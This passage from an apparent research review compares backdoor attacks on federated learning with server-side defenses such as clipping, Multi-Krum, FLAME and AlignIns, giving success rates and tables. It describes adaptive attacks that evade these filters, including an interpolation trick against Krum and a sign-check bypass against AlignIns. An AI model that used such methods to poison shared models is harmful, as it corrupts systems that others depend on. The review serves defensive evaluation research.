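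A3FL is not one of the six attacks, but it shows a limit of all these defenses. Dao and colleagues observed that optimized triggers reached success rates of up to 60% on CIFAR-10 before any client had submitted a poisoned update. The trigger exploits weaknesses already in the clean model, so a perfect filter for malicious updates would not stop it. Xu and colleagues did not test A3FL, but they found that AlignIns kept the success rate of F3BA, another attack with an optimized trigger, between 1.99% and 5.22% on CIFAR-10. The strength of such attacks evidently varies.

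### BackDFL: with and without a server

*BackDFL* (Bouchiha, Blanc and Han, 2026) mainly studies decentralized federated learning, in which clients exchange models directly with their neighbors and each client does its own averaging. It also includes one comparison with a central server, using Neurotoxin on the HAR dataset with 15% of clients malicious. HAR contains smartphone sensor readings from six kinds of physical activity.

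With a server, Multi-Krum and FLAME reduced the ASR to roughly 16% to 21%, and the backdoor did not outlast the attack. HAR has six classes, so a clean model would predict the target class about 16% of the time if the test included inputs from that class. The lowest rates on MNIST, which has ten classes, were 11% to 12%, which suggests that Bouchiha and colleagues included such inputs. Clipping, with or without noise, left a backdoor that lasted as long as the researchers tracked it. Every defense kept clean accuracy at 94% or more. These results confirm that filters can succeed against Neurotoxin where clipping fails, although only on one small task.

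The same defenses did worse without a server. Each client receives only its neighbors' models, so it has fewer updates to compare, and it compares them with its own model, which may already be poisoned. In the default network, 20 clients had ten neighbors each, and after local training each client averaged its own model equally with its neighbors' combined model. The table shows the highest ASR and, in brackets, the lowest clean accuracy among honest clients under Neurotoxin.

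| Defense | CIFAR-10, IID | CIFAR-10, non-IID | GTSRB, IID | GTSRB, non-IID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norm clipping | 24.5% (84.7%) | 25.8% (78.9%) | 35.7% (94.4%) | 29.1% (93.7%) |
| Multi-Krum | 12.8% (84.1%) | 20.5% (74.5%) | 6.0% (92.8%) | 77.3% (89.9%) |
| FLAME | 14.8% (84.5%) | 23.9% (77.5%) | 10.6% (93.2%) | 6.4% (93.0%) |

On GTSRB, Multi-Krum was the best of the three defenses with IID data and by far the worst with non-IID data, while FLAME performed about the same with both. Bouchiha and colleagues explain that Multi-Krum relies on honest updates being close together, and they spread out when clients' data differ. In Xu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results, however, Multi-Krum stopped Neurotoxin only with non-IID data.

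Training settings unrelated to the attack also changed the outcome. On non-IID GTSRB, A3FL's highest ASR against FLAME rose from 10.2% when clients made one pass over their data per round to 36.4% with five passes and 47.8% with ten. Longer local training probably drives honest models further apart, which makes them harder to tell from malicious ones.

Bouchiha and colleagues also ran DBA and scaled attacks but left out the figures because these attacks were generally less effective. They did not test AlignIns.

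### How the setup changes the ranking

The largest reversal comes from scaling, with Krum working better against unscaled updates and clipping working better against scaled ones. In the main BackFed experiments, attackers sent unscaled updates over many rounds. Krum held the fixed-pattern backdoor's ASR to 5.1%, while clipping allowed 48.9%. Dao and colleagues also ran a single-shot test in which all the malicious clients submitted scaled updates in the same round. Clipping then reduced the ASR from 99.4% to zero, but under Krum it was 75.8%. The scaled updates were far from the honest ones but close to each other, so Krum gave them good scores.

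Forced selection most helps attacks that need several clients. In the original DBA experiments on images, four attackers took part in every round. With BackFed's random selection, four attackers would be selected together in only two or three of 300 rounds. Forced selection also violates Multi-Krum's assumptions in every round rather than occasionally. A lone attacker who uses Neurotoxin benefits too, but only from submitting more updates.

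A defense can fail suddenly as the share of malicious clients grows. Xu and colleagues varied this share from 5% to 30% for the projected attack and for updates scaled by two. Multi-Krum broke down above 20%, where the model correctly labeled as few as 0.02% of triggered images. Multi-Krum generally did better at lower shares, including with one or two attackers among 20 clients. AlignIns declined only slightly up to 30%.

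### Attackers who know the defense

The attacker cannot adjust its update to each defense in any of these comparisons. Fenaux and colleagues allowed this in *Hammer and Anvil*, where the attacker knows the aggregation rule, its settings and all the honest updates of the round. They designed attacks on 13 defenses but tested only seven. They expect the other six, including AlignIns, to fail.

Their attack on Krum shows what this knowledge is worth. Let w_b be the average honest update and w_m the update the attacker would like the server to adopt. The attacker submits

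w = α · w_m + (1 − α) · w_b

and simulates Krum with different values of α to find the largest one at which Krum still selects w. Suppose w_b is (1.0, 0.1) and w_m is (1.0, −0.9). With α at 0.3, the attacker submits (1.0, −0.2), which is much closer to the honest average but still lowers the second weight. Krum then discards every other update, so nothing offsets this step. On CIFAR-10, one attacker among 20 clients reached an ASR of 97.34% with a clean accuracy of 78.85%.

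Against FLAME, attackers train their models to point in nearly the same direction as the accepted group and to be long enough that clipping doesn't weaken them further. With two attackers among 20 clients, the ASR was 55.61% and clean accuracy was 82.16%; with eight, the ASR was 98.25% and clean accuracy was 80.06%. FLAME resisted the attack better than Krum did, but it failed with far fewer attackers than the half it is supposed to tolerate.

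Fenaux and colleagues count a defense as broken when the ASR exceeds 50%. The next table shows the fewest attackers, out of 20 clients, that they needed to break a defense in three settings. Multi-Metrics is Huang and colleagues' defense.

| Defense | CIFAR-10, IID | CIFAR-10, non-IID | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| FLAME | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Multi-Metrics | 4 | 2 | 4 |

Against the strongest attacker, Multi-Metrics was harder to break than FLAME on IID CIFAR-10 but easier to break on non-IID CIFAR-10. The ranking of the two defenses therefore depends on how the experimenters divided the data.

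Their remedy is to combine a filter, which stops large deviations, with retraining on clean data, which removes small ones. If the two ranges overlap, no attack can fit between them. They found that the overlap was large enough when the filter was FLAME, Krum or Multi-Metrics. With eight of 20 clients malicious, the results on IID CIFAR-10 were:

| Filter combined with retraining | ASR | Clean accuracy |
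|---|---|---|
| FLAME | 13.66% | 74.86% |
| Krum | 26.87% | 76.03% |
| Multi-Metrics | 35.51% | 79.56% |

Fenaux and colleagues call all three combinations undefeated, but at an ASR of 35.51%, more than a third of triggered images still get the attacker's label. Clean accuracy was also five to ten points lower than in an undefended model with the same number of attackers. Clipping combined with retraining failed against four attackers, with an ASR of 67.86%.

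Fenaux and colleagues also tested the same three combinations against attacks that don't adapt to them. With eight attackers, DBA, BadNets and Neurotoxin stayed at about 4% or lower. Model replacement reached 21.69% against the combination with Krum and less than 4% against the other two. They say they also tested Constrain-and-Scale, but give no figures for it.

The claim that the combinations resist even the worst attacker rests on the assumption that the best attack on a filter is also the best attack on the combination. Fenaux and colleagues reason that in both cases the attacker wants the largest deviation the filter accepts, so they reused the attacks they had designed against the filters alone. This reasoning would be true if those attacks were the best possible and if only size mattered. But two changes of the same size can differ in how well they survive retraining. Neurotoxin is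 built on the same assumption about honest training. An attacker who also simulated the retraining might do better, but Fenaux and colleagues did not test this.

The existing adaptive tests of AlignIns are milder. In one, Xu and colleagues had each attacker copy the signs of a randomly chosen honest update, and the ASR on CIFAR-10 was 2.34%. In the other, attackers gave every entry the majority sign, and the ASR on CIFAR-10 was 1.82%. The second attack failed because perfect agreement with the majority is unusual, and AlignIns rejects scores that are too high as well as too low. An attacker who aimed for the median score would avoid this mistake.

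Fenaux and colleagues' untested attack on AlignIns goes further by training the largest entries of the update on clean data, so that their signs look honest, and putting the backdoor in the remaining entries, which the sign check ignores. The attackers also keep the update's length below the honest median and limit its alignment with the global model. However, each backdoor entry must be smaller than the smallest entry that AlignIns checks. Many small changes might be enough, since AlignIns ignores 70% of the entries by default, but an experiment would be needed to confirm this.

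### How many malicious clients are realistic?

Most of these experiments give the attacker between 5% and 40% of the clients. In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2022) argued that such shares are unrealistic for large networks of phones. They considered at most 0.1% plausible for attackers who only poison data, and 0.01% for attackers who also control the training, because those attackers must compromise the software on each device. They found that simple defenses that needed little computation were enough at these shares. However, they studied untargeted attacks, which try to reduce the model's overall accuracy, and a backdoor may require less influence.

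Bagdasaryan and colleagues' Reddit experiment supports this reservation. With model replacement, eight of 83,293 users (about 0.01%) were enough to reach 50% backdoor accuracy. But model replacement relies on scaling, and Lycklama and colleagues later found that a single scaled submission failed when the server clipped updates tightly enough. Zhuang and colleagues' layer poisoning, which doesn't rely on scaling, worked with 2% of clients malicious but not with 1%. Later evidence therefore mostly supports Shejwalkar and colleagues for large networks that clip updates. The main exceptions are backdoors that honest training hardly disturbs, which an attacker can build up over many rounds.

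Benchmarks with 20 or 100 clients can't establish how these attacks would fare against the same defenses in federated learning on phones. A single attacker among 20 clients makes up 5% of the total, which is 500 times the share that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider plausible for model poisoning.

The argument doesn't apply to a small consortium, where one dishonest member out of 20 is plausible. The tests by Xu and colleagues and by Fenaux and colleagues fit a consortium much better than a phone network, although four or eight dishonest members would still be a lot. BackFed selects clients at random, as a phone network does, but its share of malicious clients is realistic only for a small federation.

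### Results by attack and defense

The table collects the main tests of each attack against each defense when a server does the averaging. Percentages are attack success rates. Test conditions differ between cells, so the figures show whether an attack worked in a given test but can't be used to rank the attacks or the defenses. "No test found" refers to the defense used alone against the attack in that row.

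| Attack | Norm clipping | Multi-Krum | FLAME | AlignIns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constrain-and-Scale | Sun and colleagues: stopped at a bound of 3 on handwritten digits, one attacker among 30 clients in every round. Bagdasaryan and colleagues: worked on Reddit with at least 5% of the round malicious | Subramanian and colleagues: not stopped, 99.54% on CIFAR-10, three attackers among ten clients in every round | Nguyen and colleagues: stopped, 0% on Reddit, CIFAR-10 and network traffic | No test found. Xu and colleagues tested scaling by two without the constrained loss |
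| DBA | Dao and colleagues: reduced from 37.8% to 9.5% on CIFAR-10, 10% malicious, random selection. Lian and colleagues: 60.7% with added noise on CIFAR-10, 4% malicious, random selection | Dao and colleagues: stopped, 3.4% on CIFAR-10, number of attackers known. Xu and colleagues: 4.33% with IID and 53.81% with non-IID CIFAR-10, four attackers among 20 clients | Nguyen and colleagues: stopped, 3.2% on CIFAR-10. Dao and colleagues: not stopped, 49.6% on CIFAR-10, 10% malicious, random selection | Xu and colleagues: stopped, at most 2.14% on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, four attackers among 20 clients, half of their data poisoned |
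| Edge-case | Dao and colleagues: no effect, 46.8% with clipping and 46.6% without on CIFAR-10, 10% malicious, random selection | Dao and colleagues: reduced to 35.4% on CIFAR-10, number of attackers known | Nguyen and colleagues: stopped, 4.0% on CIFAR-10. Dao and colleagues: not stopped, 58.0% on CIFAR-10, 10% malicious, random selection | No test found. Xu and colleagues tested projection with a pixel trigger |
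| Neurotoxin | Zhang and colleagues: not stopped on text or images, one attacker in every attack round. Bouchiha and colleagues: not stopped on sensor data, 15% malicious | Zhu and colleagues: stopped, 0.18% on CIFAR-10, one attacker among 100 clients. Xu and colleagues: 89.18% with IID and 1.22% with non-IID CIFAR-10, four attackers among 20 clients | Zhu and colleagues: stopped with one attacker among 100 clients, but averaged 41% with three attackers and different targets. Bouchiha and colleagues: stopped on sensor data, 15% malicious | Xu and colleagues: stopped, at most 2.20% on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, four attackers among 20 clients, half of their data poisoned |
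| 3DFed | No test found | Wan and colleagues: not stopped, 97.27% on CIFAR-10, four attackers among 20 clients in every round | Wan and colleagues: 97.50% on CIFAR-10 but 1.00% on CIFAR-100, four attackers among 20 clients in every round | No test found |
| Layer poisoning | No test found | Zhuang and colleagues: not stopped, 90.12% on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, one attacker among ten clients in every round. Yan and colleagues: 20.53% on the same data and network, 10% malicious, random selection | Zhuang and colleagues: not stopped, 90.15% on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, one attacker among ten clients in every round. Yan and colleagues: not stopped, 95.61%, 10% malicious, random selection | No test found |
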